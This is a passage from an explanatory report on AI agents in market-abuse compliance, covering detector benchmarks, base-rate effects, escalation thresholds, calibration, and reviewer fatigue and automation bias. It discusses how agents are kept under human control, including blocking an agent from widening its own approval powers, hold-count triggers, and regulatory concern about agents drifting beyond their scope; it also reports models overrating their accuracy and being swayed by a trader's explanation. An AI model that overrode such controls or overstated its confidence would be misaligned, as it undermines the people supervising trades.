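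A typical error is to flag an innocent record because of the surrounding trades. In one example, an account bought 29 shares and then sold 39, while a different account repeatedly bought and sold 300 at a time. Kimi and Flash flagged the small purchase as wash trading, and Astra and Fable cleared it. But the models still need the surrounding trades. In an earlier test on 90 targets, DeepSeek V4 Pro had an F1 of zero when it was given only the marked record and 52.9% when it was also given the surrounding trades.

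### Why the trained detector did better

The logistic regression had a large advantage because the same program generated its training examples and the test. For example, manipulative trades near the close are always for 800 shares in that program, while real manipulators don't use one fixed size. A detector that has seen labelled examples can learn this pattern, which may partly explain the perfect score on marking the close.

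The program also labelled some records using facts that it didn't show the models. A trade counted as marking the close if it was among the last three records of an artificial trading period, but the models weren't told when the period ended. Whether a wash trade counted as positive depended on its position in the full sequence, which the models couldn't see either. Some of their answers may therefore have been marked wrong only because the label was arbitrary. The logistic regression didn't have these facts either, but it could learn from its training examples what usually went with each label.

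ReguBench therefore shows that a firm with good labelled cases should try a simple trained detector first, but not that logistic regression is better than language models at finding abuse in real markets. It's unknown how much the language models would gain from the same 900 examples. Giving them the 17 calculated numbers didn't reliably help, and Fable's F1 fell by 3.5 points, so trouble with the arithmetic probably doesn't explain the gap.

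When Luo and colleagues replaced the revealing account names with neutral ones but kept the trades identical, F1 fell by 8.0 points for Astra, 10.1 for Kimi, 13.5 for Fable (from 83.5%) and 18.1 for Flash. A vendor's test that leaves such clues in the data could make a model look much better than it is.

Results also depended on the wording and order of the instructions. One rearrangement, with the same evidence and task, cut Fable's F1 score by 8.1 points and Astra's by 3.4. Another raised Fable's score by 1.9 points.

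Surveillance staff would also see more of the market than the models did. ReguBench gives the price of each order but not the best prices in the market at that moment. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, used detailed order data from cryptocurrency exchanges and found that a spoofing detector has to consider how far an order is from the best current price.

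### What happens when violations are rare

Precision would be much lower in real trading, where far fewer than half of all records are violations. If 100 of 200 records were violations, Fable would catch about 75 of them. Since its precision is also about 75%, it would wrongly flag about 25% of the 100 legitimate records.

If a broker had 100,000 records, of which 100 were violations, Fable would still catch about 75 of them. But it would also wrongly flag 25% of the other 99,900 records, producing about 25,000 false alerts, and its precision would fall to about 0.3%.

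The logistic regression's precision and recall were both 90.4%, which implies that it flags about 9.6% of innocent records. On the same 100,000 records, it would produce about 90 true alerts and 9,600 false ones, so its precision would be about 0.9%.

Both calculations are illustrative. Every innocent target in ReguBench came from a scenario that also contained manipulation, and an innocent record on a quiet day should be easier to clear. Many false alerts might also concern the same account, so one investigation could cover them all. Still, the error rate would have to fall a long way. A detector that raised 75 true alerts could raise only 425 false ones, or about 0.4% of innocent records, to reach even 15% precision. ReguBench is too small to verify such a rate, because its 450 innocent targets would yield only about two false alerts.

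A language model makes more sense as a second step, after other software has picked out the suspicious records. In the earlier example, an agent sorted a broker's 100 alerts and dismissed only one of the 15 real ones. With Fable's error rates, it would dismiss about four of the real alerts and keep about 21 of the 85 false ones. Precision would still rise from 15% to about 35%, but the broker would catch only 11 of its 20 violations.

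### Detectors against a manipulator that adapts

ReguBench's manipulators follow fixed templates, but a real manipulator can change methods after learning what triggers an alert. Nandi and colleagues tested this in TradeGauntlet, their simulated market. A search program tried many trading schedules and favoured those that triggered none of a set of fixed conduct rules and benefited from price moves caused by their own displayed orders. It selected 24 schedules, and the team ran each in 100 new sessions.

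The rules caught none of these 2,400 sessions. They had caught 64 of 100 sessions with randomly chosen schedules, so they could sometimes catch a manipulator who made no effort to avoid them.

A second detector, another logistic regression, was trained on 600 sessions of random schedules and 50 sessions of legitimate trading. It used seven measures of each session, such as the share of displayed orders that the trader cancelled. It caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large legitimate market maker, which often replaced its quotes.

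The same detector flagged none of the 400 sessions by four other legitimate traders. Its overall false-alert rate was therefore 3%, but all the false alerts fell on one kind of trader. A broker with many market makers among its clients would have a much higher rate than one that serves pension funds. A simpler detector, based on the ratio of orders to trades, caught 76% of the evasive sessions and flagged 22 of the large market maker's sessions. Combining all the detectors caught no more evasive sessions and flagged 23 of the large market maker's.

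The trained detector's perfect catch rate probably overstates how well it would work elsewhere. Its training sessions came from the same family of schedules as the test, and it relied most on a trading habit that all the evasive schedules shared and the legitimate traders lacked. A manipulator without that habit would be harder to catch. Nandi and colleagues ran a new search for schedules that would evade all the detectors at once and found none, but they searched only within the same family.

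The simulated prices were also unusually stable. When Nandi and colleagues replayed some of the schedules on real price movements from two Nasdaq stocks, without a gate, the fixed rules raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. A new search on the real prices reduced this to 3 or 4 of 30, but the benefit from moving prices held up in only one of the three settings. Avoiding detection by even simple rules can therefore mean losing that benefit.

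Nandi and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to devise evasive schedules. It refused in all 240 rounds, but the search program shows that a manipulator can devise them without a language model.

### Results from real markets

Tests on real data need a list of confirmed violations, which rarely exists. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) instead used the dates in regulators' cases. India's securities regulator, SEBI, had identified 18 days of alleged manipulation involving options on an index of bank shares. The allegations come from an interim order, which is contested.

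Chen and Hybinette trained their detectors on data from 2022, set the alert thresholds using data from 2023 and tested the detectors on data from 2024, when 10 of 209 trading days were on SEBI's list. Their main detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. It flagged 41 days, including all 10 on the list, for a precision of 24%. Flagging days at random would give a precision of about 5%.

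The true precision may be higher. SEBI chose the 30 most profitable days for close examination, so its list could omit a less profitable day with the same pattern. But some of the other alerts probably reflect ordinary market turmoil. The two highest-scoring days outside the list were 4 and 5 June 2024, when the results of India's general election came out.

Volatile days are a problem for any such detector because a manipulator can choose them to hide abusive trades. Chen and Hybinette tried to adjust for volatility by training separate models for calm and turbulent markets. The number of alert days fell from 41 to 26, but the detector then missed 3 of the 10 listed days.

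Several of the detectors missed 10 July 2024, one of two test days with alleged marking of the close. The index was almost flat in the final hour, but SEBI, which could see who was trading, found aggressive activity amounting to more than 35% of market-wide volume in the relevant futures. For this kind of abuse, knowing who placed the orders may matter more than a better model. A detector that works only on prices also can't identify a suspect.

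Chen and Hybinette ran a second test on thinly traded American shares from a 2026 SEC complaint, which alleges that a trader repeatedly pushed up prices with rapid orders and sold within minutes. In a broader sample of those shares, an autoencoder flagged 30 of the 31 days of alleged manipulation, but also 28 of 49 comparison days. The Indian detectors had relied partly on how fast the options' sensitivity to the index was changing. The nearest equivalent for shares, the speed of price changes, was almost useless on its own, while the shape of the rise and fall was much more informative. A firm therefore can't assume that a detector tuned to one market will work in another.

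None of these detectors is a language model. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) used one on real events, but for a narrower question. Shadow trading means using inside information about one company to trade the shares of another that the news is likely to affect. The study tested whether companies that a language model rated as similar also had unusual share price moves when the news came out. It found evidence of this in only 14 of 30 events, and no reliable link overall. When the banks BB&T and SunTrust announced their merger, for example, shares in all the comparable banks rose, regardless of how similar the model had rated them. A compliance agent that relied on such ratings to choose which related shares to watch would often watch the wrong ones.

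Tests on insider dealing itself have the same base-rate problem as ReguBench. *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach* (2025) reports a benchmark accuracy of about 85% at separating lawful from unlawful insider transactions. If only one transaction in a thousand were unlawful, a 15% error rate on lawful ones would produce about 150 false alerts for every unlawful transaction.

Regulators have described their own systems in more general terms. The president of Germany's BaFin said the results of its analysis system had become more accurate (Sims, 2025, *German financial watchdog*). South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service calls its VISTA platform a core tool in cryptocurrency cases (Jun, 2026, *Korea bolsters AI capabilities to tackle crypto market manipulation*). In August 2026, the agency added a real-time system that combines generative AI with machine learning (Crowdfund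 Insider, 2026, *South Korea Deploys AI enabled System to Detect Crypto Market Manipulation*). The systems' use in real cases suggests that investigators find the alerts helpful, but it doesn't measure how many violations the systems miss.

Higher spending on AI has so far done little to reduce false alerts at banks. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 90% of institutions in 1LoD's survey still had alert-heavy surveillance, and that false alerts had not improved meaningfully since 2024. The survey was commissioned by Shield, which sells communications monitoring and benefits if banks see the problem as unsolved.

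Many firms may not know how accurate their surveillance is. Chmiel (2026), in *BMLL and Features Analytics Team Up to Tackle Market Abuse Detection*, gives this as the reason for a partnership between a supplier of historical order data and a company that detects market abuse. The two companies plan to sell tests of how well existing surveillance tools catch wrongdoing. The claim helps them sell the tests, but it is plausible because recall is hard to measure.

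## Which alerts the agent must send to a person

None of the detectors described so far is accurate enough for a firm to act on every result without checking it, so the firm has to decide which of an agent's conclusions take effect immediately and which a person must review first. The decision depends on both how often the agent is wrong and what it would do next.

### What an agent could do alone

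A firm could give a compliance agent up to six powers over orders and alerts. These powers differ in how much damage a mistake would do and how likely people are to notice it.

| Action | Result of a mistake | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an order | A violation reaches the market | Perhaps surveillance, the next day |
| Hold an order | A lawful order waits | The trader, within minutes |
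| Block an order | A lawful order never trades | The trader, at once |
| Close an alert | A real violation gets no investigation | Probably nobody |
| Release a hold | An order that already looked doubtful reaches the market | Perhaps surveillance, the next day |
| Report to a regulator | An innocent person comes under suspicion | The regulator, after some work |

An agent should close an alert only if it has found an innocent explanation, such as a client's message withdrawing the order. Finding no sign of guilt isn't enough, because the relevant messages may be on a phone the agent can't search. The rule needs to be this strict because nobody complains when an agent closes an alert about a real violation, whereas the firm soon hears from traders when an agent stops a lawful order. The same problem exists in cybersecurity, where a closed alert may get no further review, according to *From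 Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

In the EU, an agent can draft a firm's report of suspicious trades to a regulator, but an employee has to take charge of sending it. This is because the reporting form in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) asks for the name and position of the person in charge of the submission.

An agent also shouldn't be able to widen its own powers. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. Each night the agent may propose changes to its own trading rules, but ordinary code rejects any change to the level of human approval they require. A compliance agent could likewise suggest that a type of alert is low-risk, but a person would have to agree before the agent could start closing such alerts.

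### Three positions on autonomy

The most cautious position is that a person decides every alert, and the agent only gathers evidence and drafts the case. Deutsche Bank's planned system, which flags anomalies to a compliance officer, fits this description. FINRA's guidance for 2026 lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks. The argument for this position is that people know things the software doesn't. For two and a half weeks, Zhang's operator had to approve every rule change from the agent's nightly review, and rejected two of six. Both had passed all the automatic checks, but the operator disagreed with the agent about where semiconductor shares were heading.

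The drawback is cost. If a review costs $60, the broker with 100 alerts a day spends $6,000 a day reviewing them, and 85 of them are false.

Others would let the agent close low-risk alerts while people check a sample. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) explains the reasoning as it applies to content moderation: software accepts a model's decision if it seems reliable enough, and otherwise sends it to a person. How reliable it must be depends on the costs of a review and of an error. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's guidance to mean that the regulator expects "at least some level of human oversight and/or modified quality control testing", which seems to allow sampling.

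But sampling measures errors much better than it catches them. In the earlier example, the agent dismissed 61 of the broker's 100 alerts, and one of the 61 was real. If people check six of the 61, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the real one. Over a year they would get a good estimate of the agent's error rate, but most of the wrongly closed alerts would stay closed.

Zhang's experience suggests that later review can also be slow. For five weeks after the first period, the nightly rule changes took effect without approval. The agent added 19 rules, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days, though the operator may have had other reasons to remove some of them. Eight days is a long time if the agent has wrongly cleared a trader who is still manipulating prices.

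In the remaining position, the agent only advises and fixed rules act. Rashie wants to separate the AI's "thinking" from the software's "doing", arguing that financial regulation demands certainty. The American market access rule doesn't support that claim, as explained earlier. A more modest argument for the same design is that an agent that only advises may be easier to supervise. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's duties of supervision and record-keeping change materially once an AI system can act rather than only generate content.

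Fixed rules work well for position limits, but they can't decide whether somebody traded on inside information. An agent that is only meant to advise can also, in effect, close alerts if ordinary code closes every alert it scores below 10.

A firm could combine approaches by using fixed rules to enforce numerical limits, having people decide all cases of suspected market abuse, and letting the agent close alerts where a mistake would do little harm.

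### Stopping orders without access to trading systems

According to Almazora, FINRA's report of 7 December 2026 suggests that agents should have no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, because agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. The suggestion isn't binding, but an agent that stops orders appears to need the access that FINRA advises against.

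One option is to let the agent stop an order but never release, change or send one. For example, it could add the order's number to a list. Ordinary code in the order management system would hold the orders on that list, and only a supervisor could remove an entry. The agent would then need no login to the trading system, but a strict examiner might object because its output would still affect what happens there. A firm that wants to follow the suggestion to the letter could have the agent alert a person, who then places the hold, but the order may trade before that person reacts.

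The case for this one-way power is that a wrongly held order can usually trade later, but nobody can recall a completed trade. But in the simulated market of Nandi and colleagues, automatic checks reduced one model's two-sided fills by about 15%. A faulty agent that held every order would shut down the firm's trading.

Zhang's system has a safeguard that a firm could adapt for this. If the account falls too far from its peak, a switch makes the agent's rule changes need human approval again until a person resets it. The account never fell that far, so the switch is untested in practice. For a compliance agent, the trigger could be the number of holds, so that after 50 in an hour, say, the agent could only raise alerts until somebody had found out what was wrong.

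### How much human analysis the law requires

European law partly determines which market abuse alerts the agent must send to a person. Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation requires trading venues, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis" when they look for suspicious orders. The preamble adds that appropriately trained staff should carry out this analysis, though it also expects some automation. The UK kept the requirement after it left the EU, in *Article 3 Prevention, monitoring and detection* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), its markets regulator.

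The regulation doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to read every alert. A firm could probably let an agent close duplicates and obvious data errors if people read the rest and a sample of the closed ones. The firm would find it much harder to defend a system in which the agent closed most alerts and nobody checked them. Firms must also keep their analysis of suspicious orders for five years, including the reasons for not reporting a case, so an agent that closes such alerts has to record why.

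In the United States, FINRA's guidance for 2026 only advises firms to consider where to put a "human in the loop". A more recent proposal better indicates how FINRA might approach risk-based review, although it concerns communications with customers, not trading. At present, most written material that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days needs a qualified supervisor's approval before the firm uses it. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA (2026) proposed letting firms decide which categories need advance approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's experience and any history of problems. A firm that let some material go out without review would have to train its staff, monitor whether they follow its procedures and keep evidence of both.

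FINRA says the current rule is hard to apply partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated material. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026. Firms could sort trading alerts by similar factors, such as the complexity of the instrument or the trader's record. The analogy is limited because a firm usually can't undo a trade the way it can withdraw and correct a misleading brochure, and because a manipulator tries to look low-risk.

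### Alerts that the rules send to a person

Some types of alert should go to a person even when the agent classifies them as harmless. Regulation supports this most clearly for override requests. RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to have a person authorise any blocked order they still want to send. The same practice makes sense for other firms, because a trader's explanation can sway a model, as one did with Claude Fable in Luo and colleagues' order-checking study. For example, a portfolio manager might write that an order over the 5% limit is fine because another purchase is about to be cancelled. A supervisor can wait until the cancellation has gone through before authorising the order.

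The agent should also send suspected insider dealing and manipulation to a person. In the EU and UK, the requirement for human analysis makes this necessary. Elsewhere, the main reason is that these cases depend on what somebody knew or intended. An employee who bought shares two days before a takeover bid may have had inside information or read a newspaper article.

In such cases the agent also has to be careful about whom it contacts. The European Commission's regulation forbids a firm from letting the suspect know about a report, including by asking the suspect for information to complete the form. A routine message asking a trader for an explanation could therefore reveal the report, as could a hold notice that gives "suspected insider dealing" as the reason. The person who takes over the case should decide whether anyone may contact the trader.

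The rules also provide some basis for sending a person patterns that span several alerts or accounts. The regulation requires systems that can analyse orders "individually and comparatively", and according to its preamble, repeated behaviour can justify a suspicion that no single order would. Suppose an agent has closed 12 alerts about one trader's cancelled orders in a month, each time because the price had just moved. If it looks at alerts one at a time, it will close the thirteenth as well. A simple counter could send the third such alert in a month to a person, along with the first two.

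Repeated near-breaches of a client's limit deserve the same treatment, though only as good practice. A fund that ends eight days out of ten at 4.9% against a 5% limit may be well managed, but a single price rise could put it in breach, and the client might want to know.

### Alerts that need a person for practical reasons

An agent should escalate when rules are ambiguous or conflict. For example, a mandate might require the manager to sell any bond within 30 days of it losing its investment-grade rating, while the firm's restricted list bars trading in that issuer's bonds. The agent can explain the conflict, but someone with authority has to choose which rule to follow, perhaps after asking the client. If the firm records the decision as a new rule, the agent doesn't need to escalate the same conflict again.

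The agent should also escalate when data is missing. Without last night's holdings file, for example, it can't tell whether a purchase would break a limit. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes fixed-rule checks on an AI agent's actions. These let an action through if a check crashes, to avoid blocking valid actions. Zhang's system instead sends a model's answer to a person if the software can't read it. Escalating is safer for a mandate check. But a failed data feed would hold every order at once, so the agent should send one alert about the outage instead of one for each order.

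Worse, a failure may produce no alert. Four of Zhang's strategies went unmonitored for days because their files still had the status "draft", while every screen showed them as normal. A compliance agent should therefore also report any accounts it isn't checking.

Alerts about senior or compliance staff need a separate route, because the usual recipient may be the suspect or work for the suspect. If the chief compliance officer buys shares in a company on the restricted list, the alert shouldn't appear in the compliance department's queue. It could go to the general counsel or a board member. The firm should name the recipient in advance rather than let the agent choose. In a small firm where the chief compliance officer is also the general counsel, the recipient may have to be an outside lawyer. The EU regulation doesn't prescribe such a route, but it limits knowledge of a report to people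 who need it for their work.

Finally, a person should review any order on which the agent and a fixed rule disagree. The order should wait until that person decides, whether the rule or the agent objected. When the disagreement is about a numerical limit, the agent is usually wrong, but not always. In Zhang's system, one rule was supposed to cap purchases of Nvidia shares at 12% of the portfolio. Its author had written the cap as 12, but the system stored percentages as decimals (20% as 0.2), so no position could ever reach the cap. The agent found the mistake in its nightly review, and the operator approved the correction. If the same disagreement recurs, one review can settle all the cases.

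### A threshold for the remaining alerts

For everything else, the firm can compare the cost of asking a person with the loss it expects to avoid. Let p be the probability that the order is a violation, L the loss if it goes through, and r the chance that a reviewer catches it. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the firm also pays c for the reviewer's time and d for the delay. Escalation is cheaper when

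p × L > p × (1 − r) × L + c + d,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c + d.

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of violations, a missed one costs $500,000, the review costs $60 and the delay costs $340. The threshold is then $400 / $400,000 = 0.001, so the agent should escalate any order with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a violation.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a similar result for AI agents in general, though they assume that the person is always right (r = 1). They show that a threshold of this kind gives the lowest expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost.

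The threshold depends heavily on L, the cost of a missed violation, which firms can rarely estimate well. If L is $50,000, the threshold rises to 1%; if L is $5 million, it falls to 0.01%. An alert about a completed trade delays nothing, so d is zero and the threshold falls to 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. A less reliable reviewer raises the threshold because there is less to gain from asking. The formula leaves out the cost of reviewers wrongly stopping lawful orders, which would raise the threshold further.

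The same calculation can be used to decide when an agent should close alerts by itself. Of the 61 surveillance alerts that the agent dismissed in the earlier example, one was a real violation. Having people read all 61 would cost $3,660 and give an 80% chance of catching it. Letting the agent close them is therefore cheaper only if a missed violation costs less than about $4,600. A late form may cost less than that, but insider dealing is unlikely to. The agent should close more serious alerts only if it can pick out a group in which far fewer than one in 61 are violations.

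Higher error rates can be acceptable where mistakes do less harm. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA describes a 13% rate of non-compliance as relatively low for one category of fund advertising, and proposes that firms file this material after first use instead of before.

### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the orders to which it gives a 1% probability of being violations are violations. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this indirectly on eight models, using recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without information about its likely accuracy.

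The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Some errors canceled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The models also differed in how much risk they took. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its likely accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. If a firm switches models, even within one supplier's range, the number of escalations could change sharply.

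When the prompt stated that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 75.8% of cases, up from 64.7%. With more reasoning as well, it reached 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved unless it also reasoned at length. Extra training to write out the cost calculation made Qwen almost perfect, but only when the prompt supplied its likely accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary code can do the cost calculation, so the hard part is finding p.

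None of these is among the strongest current models, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But the test was also much easier than order checking. It treated an error as four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of error exceeds 25%, not 0.1%.

At such a low threshold, small errors in the agent's estimates matter. If the estimates are half a percentage point too low, the agent escalates an order only when the true probability of a violation exceeds 0.6%. It would pass an order with a 0.5% probability, although a review would save $1,600 on average. If the estimates are half a point too high, the agent escalates every order, which would cost the broker with 10,000 orders a day $4 million daily.

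The probabilities that models give may be too coarse for this purpose. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and is mostly a multiple of five. A stated confidence of 100% that an order is lawful implies no risk, and 95% implies a risk 50 times the threshold.

A firm could instead ask the model many times and count the answers. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that this gave better-calibrated probabilities than asking for them directly with GPT-4.1-mini, but more overconfident ones with the newer GPT-5.4-nano. Measuring a probability near 0.1% would also take thousands of runs per order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated when its internal probabilities are well calibrated, or the reverse. A supplier's calibration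 test is therefore useful only if it covers the kind of probability the firm will use.

A more reliable method is to treat the agent's number only as a score. The firm groups past alerts by type and score, has people review a random sample from each group, and uses the share of real violations as p. Even if reviewers found no violations, they would have to check about 3,000 alerts to be 95% confident that the true rate was below a threshold of 0.1%. At $60 each, that would cost $180,000 for one group. A large bank might pay that for a common type of alert. A small adviser couldn't, and would do better to rely on the fixed classes above and escalate most of the rest.

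### When there are too few reviewers

If 400 held orders a day exceed the threshold but staff can review only 50, they should start with the orders that have the largest expected savings (p × r × L), not those most likely to be violations. With r = 0.8, reviewing an order with a 0.5% chance of a $5 million violation saves an expected $20,000, compared with $4,000 for an order with a 10% chance of a $50,000 violation.

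If all 400 orders have the same L of $500,000 and the fiftieth has a p of 1%, the threshold has in practice increased tenfold. Reviewing one more order with a p of 0.9% would save $3,200 after costs. A firm that records the alerts it skipped can use this calculation to decide whether to hire another reviewer. But it shouldn't drop the fixed classes to save time, because human analysis is still required when the queue is long.

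Reviewers could also save time by looking at only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which questions to put to people after an AI model has answered all of them. People add most on questions where the AI's answers poorly predict theirs and the answer affects the outcome. In a test on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, human views on three of ten aspects predicted the final scores almost as well as human views on all ten. A language model had extracted those views from existing reviews, so the test only approximates real reviewing. In the takeover example, an agent can probably establish when the employee bought the shares, so the reviewer's time is better spent on whether the employee's messages show knowledge of the deal.

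### What an escalation should contain

An alert should give the reviewer enough information to decide without repeating the investigation. For suspected market abuse, the EU reporting form is a good starting list of what to include. It covers the instrument, the time and time zone, the price and volume, who placed the order, who changed or cancelled it, and the reasons for suspicion. Its suggested content also includes a comparison of the order with the person's trading over the past 12 months. An agent that collects these details from the start saves time if the case later becomes a report.

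An alert from an order check should name the rule and show the figures the check used, with the time of each. It should also include any innocent explanations the agent found and any records it couldn't get. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), on money-laundering alerts, gives the analyst three possible outcomes: dismiss the alert, keep monitoring, or open a full case. Continued monitoring would suit a near-breach that isn't worth investigating yet.

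The agent should state probabilities as numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to words like "unlikely" than people do, so the agent and the reviewer may understand the same word differently. The agent should also show what the number is based on. "Two of the last 400 alerts like this were violations" is more useful than the model's own estimate of 0.5%.

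The information must also still be correct when somebody reads it. Zhang's approval screen shows the price when the order was triggered, the current price and whether the market is open. An earlier version showed the time an order was submitted as the time of the trade, a 17-hour error that misled the operator. In an insider dealing case, an error like that could make a purchase executed after the news seem to have come before it.

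### Deadlines for reporting to a regulator

The European Commission's regulation requires firms to report "without delay" once they have formed a reasonable suspicion. It sets no deadline in hours or days, but expects them to analyse the case as quickly as practicable. They may not hold a report back to add more suspicious trades or to send it with others. If the suspicion arises only later, for example when a company announces a takeover, the firm must still report and explain the delay.

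The regulation doesn't settle when a suspicion forms in a firm that uses an agent. If the agent concludes on Monday that a trade was probably insider dealing, and a compliance officer first reads the case on Thursday, the firm could argue that the suspicion formed on Thursday because the law requires human analysis. A regulator could reply that three days in a queue is not "as quickly as practicable", and the agent's log would show the delay. It is safer to count from Monday and set an internal limit, such as one working day, for a person to start reviewing suspected abuse.

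### When nobody answers a hold

People can take a long time to respond. Zhang's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the six proposed rule changes. The shortest decision took 11 minutes and the longest, over a weekend, took 80.7 hours. Those decisions weren't urgent, and a trading desk has more staff, but an agent may place a hold at lunchtime or minutes before the close, so the firm has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

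When nobody responds to a held order, it is better to alert a second person after a few minutes and cancel the order at the end of the day, so that the trader has to submit it again. If the order went through when the hold lapsed, traders could get past the check by waiting for a busy moment, and if the hold never lapsed, somebody might release the order days later at a price that no longer makes sense. The approval links in Zhang's system similarly expire after 24 hours.

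This default can do harm when an order reduces risk. Suppose a fund wants to sell $2 million of a falling share shortly before the close, and waiting until morning would probably cost it 3%, or $60,000. Setting d to $60,000 raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 15%. Below that threshold, the agent should let the sale through and alert a person afterwards.

Some systems exempt orders that reduce exposure from their checks. Zhang's limits on order value never stop the agent from closing an options position, because trapping someone in a position is itself dangerous. The checks in the simulated market of Nandi and colleagues always allow cancellations. A firm can also let through any sale that brings a holding closer to its numerical limit.

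The exception can't cover all sales, though. Selling before bad news is a common form of insider dealing, so a suspicious sale or one in a restricted share may have to wait for a supervisor, even while the price falls. The firm therefore needs a supervisor on call whenever the market is open. A cancellation can be the last step in spoofing, but refusing it would leave the misleading order in the market, so the agent should let it through and escalate the pattern.

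## What happens when a compliance officer reviews an alert

Sending an alert to a person helps only if that person decides better than the agent would have alone. This is often difficult because reviewers have too many alerts to read and tend to trust the software that generated them.

### The steps of a review

In the earlier alert, a trader bought 500 shares and, two seconds later, cancelled an order to sell 20,000. The compliance officer sees the agent's summary, links to the records behind it and a recommendation. The agent might recommend closing the alert because the client withdrew the large order by chat.

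The officer should check the deciding facts against the original records by opening the chat, confirming that it concerns this order, and comparing its time with the cancellation time. If the trader cancelled at 10:14:05 and the client wrote at 10:14:30, the message can't be the reason. The officer also needs to look at what the agent couldn't search, such as phone recordings, and at earlier alerts about the same trader.

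After reviewing an alert about a completed trade, the officer can dismiss the alert, keep watching the trader or open a full case, which may end in a report to the regulator. A held order needs a quicker decision to release or reject it. An officer without authority over the trader has to pass that decision to a supervisor.

The officer should record the reason for every decision in a form that somebody else can check. "Client withdrew the order by chat at 10:14:03, phone line not searched" is much better than "No sign of manipulation", which is nearly useless a year later. The officer should also list the records they opened and note whether they agreed with the agent. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the firm can then see whether the officer misjudged the evidence or never looked at it.

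### How much work the alerts create

At the error rates Claude Fable showed in ReguBench, 100,000 trading records would produce about 25,000 false alerts. If a compliance officer spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A broker that produced that many records every day would need about 700 reviewers, each spending six hours a day on false alerts.

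The ten minutes is an assumption, and firms publish little data that could replace it. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes a median of six minutes per case and notes that the figure has no public source. Because some cases take much longer, the average in its model is about 7.2 minutes. At that average, the 25,000 alerts would still take 3,000 hours.

The smaller broker with 100 alerts a day needs about 17 hours of review, so three people could manage. If an agent cut the list to 39 alerts, one person could almost review them alone. But an insider dealing case may take days, while other alerts keep arriving.

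### Alert fatigue

Reviewers who see mostly false alerts may start to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Much of the research on it comes from cybersecurity. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on security analysts, reports that intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

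Security analysts also cope by suppressing whole types of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on the software's scores, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). A compliance officer could easily do the same, for example by reading only the alerts that an agent scores above 80.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. When the officers were mentally fatigued, they added less to profits beyond what the recommendations achieved. The effect of fatigue is much harder to measure in a compliance department, because a lender eventually learns which loans default, while a compliance department may never learn that an alert it dismissed was real.

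### Automation bias

An attentive reviewer can also accept a wrong verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error this can cause. An officer may follow bad advice, such as closing a real alert because the agent recommended it, or miss a problem the agent didn't flag, such as a suspicious account the officer never looks at.

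Wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures trust in supposed AI advice rather than the performance of a real product.

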